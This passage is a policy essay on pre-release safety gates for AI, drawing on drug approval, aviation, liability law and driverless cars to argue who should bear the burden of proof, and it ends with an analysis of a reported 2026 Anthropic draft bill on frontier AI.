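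AI companies face similar pressure. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it warned that without the law's transparency requirements, developers could have growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that makers of self-driving cars also had significant incentives to cut corners.

Companies that write their own rules can also change them. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to defining its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. The definition was to include the test results that would give early warning of ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated,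 that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4.

Revising a policy doesn't necessarily show weakness, since a requirement in the 2023 version may have turned out to be impractical. Anthropic also disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website. But Anthropic wanted to release the model and had itself decided which conditions the model had to meet.

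Outside regulation helps only if the regulator is willing to find problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that, before the Fukushima disaster, officials and companies in Japanese nuclear power followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

Courts can add pressure in the other direction. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owners negligent because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats did not have one either, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The court's comparison resembles the waiting rule. If courts treated AI developers the same way, a company that skipped a cheap trial could not defend itself by saying that its competitors had skipped it too.

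Liability is a poor substitute for a gate when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or when victims cannot trace its source. American law caps nuclear operators' liability for accidents this large, but as Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap does not limit how much harm an accident can do.

The premise that the gate will hold is therefore the least secure of the four. This weakness is a reason to give the decision to someone who does not profit from the release, and to publish every waiver. It does not justify releasing systems without a gate, because developers would face the same pressure without one.

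### Hazards that arise in use

A gate at the developer also misses hazards that arise only where people use the system. The company that trains the hospital's model cannot know that nurses recheck the routine queue every 50 minutes on busy nights. A model can pass every test at the company and become dangerous when a hospital lets it discharge patients.

Other industries have responded by giving users duties. In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance that made banks responsible for validating the financial models they used, including those bought from other companies. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must arrange competent human oversight and monitor how the systems perform. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the heavier duties of a provider.

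A hospital cannot do the developer's job, however. It has no access to the training data and could not detect that a model helps people make weapons. A check at the hospital also would not protect anyone from a model that did harm before its release. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up their own research. Such a model needs gates before internal use, at release, and wherever someone connects it to a dangerous task.

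Each extra gate can delay a good version. If the developer shares its test results, the hospital can limit its own trial to local questions, such as whether nurses notice wrong rankings.

### The precautionary principle and bans

Critics often treat conservative gates as a case of the precautionary principle, which has many versions. Under a well-known version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until those who propose it have shown that it will do no harm.

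Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* (2018) argues against a strong version of conservative gating, in which driverless cars must wait until everyone is completely certain that they are safer. It argues that this would take decades, while nearly 40,000 people died on American roads each year. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that a principle that forbids serious risks forbids every option, since both acting and not acting can cause serious harm.

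The waiting rule avoids Sunstein's objection because it counts the harm from delay as well as the harm from release. The rule supported releasing the update for the new disease even though the update might have been dangerous. It is closer to the Rio version, which also considers cost, but it adds a requirement that waiting be likely to reveal or prevent something.

A gate also differs from a ban, such as the one Perrow wanted on nuclear power, because a ban applies whatever evidence the developer produces. California's order against Waymo would be called a ban in everyday language, but it is a gate in this sense because it stays in force until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. A gate whose conditions are impossible to meet, such as proof that a model could never cause a death, is a ban in practice.

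### Who has to prove what

The law already puts the burden of proof on the developer in some industries. An American aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the FAA's safety standards before the design can carry passengers. Drug companies have a similar duty, which Congress needed two attempts to create.

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a set period, normally 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. The system depended on her persistence, since the company could have sold the drug if the FDA had not responded. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. In 1962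 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

The new system also had drawbacks. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law had caused.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author who finds it odd that road tests of driverless cars continue when a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted. The death rate in the road tests should be compared with the rate for human drivers, who kill people too. But pedestrians, unlike people in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

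In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill on frontier AI that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and have independent evaluators assess them. But according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. To block the model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

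| System | Who has to show what | What happens if nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|
| New American airliner | The manufacturer, that the design meets safety standards | It cannot carry passengers |
| New American drug | The manufacturer, that the drug is safe and works | It cannot go on sale |
| Waymo's driverless cars on Californian freeways | Waymo, that it has corrected the problems | They stay off the freeways |
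| Frontier model under the October draft | The government, that there is an imminent risk of catastrophe | The developer can release it |

The word "imminent" makes the test especially hard for the government to meet. With 1,000 lives at stake, the waiting rule could justify a delay when the chance of danger was one in 4,000, and no official could present that to a judge as an imminent catastrophe. A likely danger might also fail the test if it was slow, for example if a terrorist group would need a year to turn a model's advice into a weapon. Anthropic's framework from June had proposed a lower bar, a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

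thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin's objection that the bill would also require the government to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" overall, but noted that it did not require evaluators to be licensed by the government. Bullock expected unlicensed evaluators to compete for developers' business by offering the least troublesome assessments.

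*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He added that the draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and that Anthropic was looking at ways to prevent developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

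The worry about abuse is reasonable, since a president could use emergency powers to punish a company for its politics. Bullock also thought that people who take safety seriously might want to limit these powers if they did not trust the government to use them well. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would accept more risk of abuse by letting the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

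A court can protect developers without making the government prove its case before it acts. The newsletter thezvi proposes that officials should be able to stop a model at once, and that the developer should then be able to challenge the order quickly. A wrongful order would still do harm. In June 2026 export restrictions forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which according to thezvi did permanent damage to confidence in American technology. But a judge could lift a wrongful order within days if the hearing was fast enough, while the release of a pathogen could not be undone.
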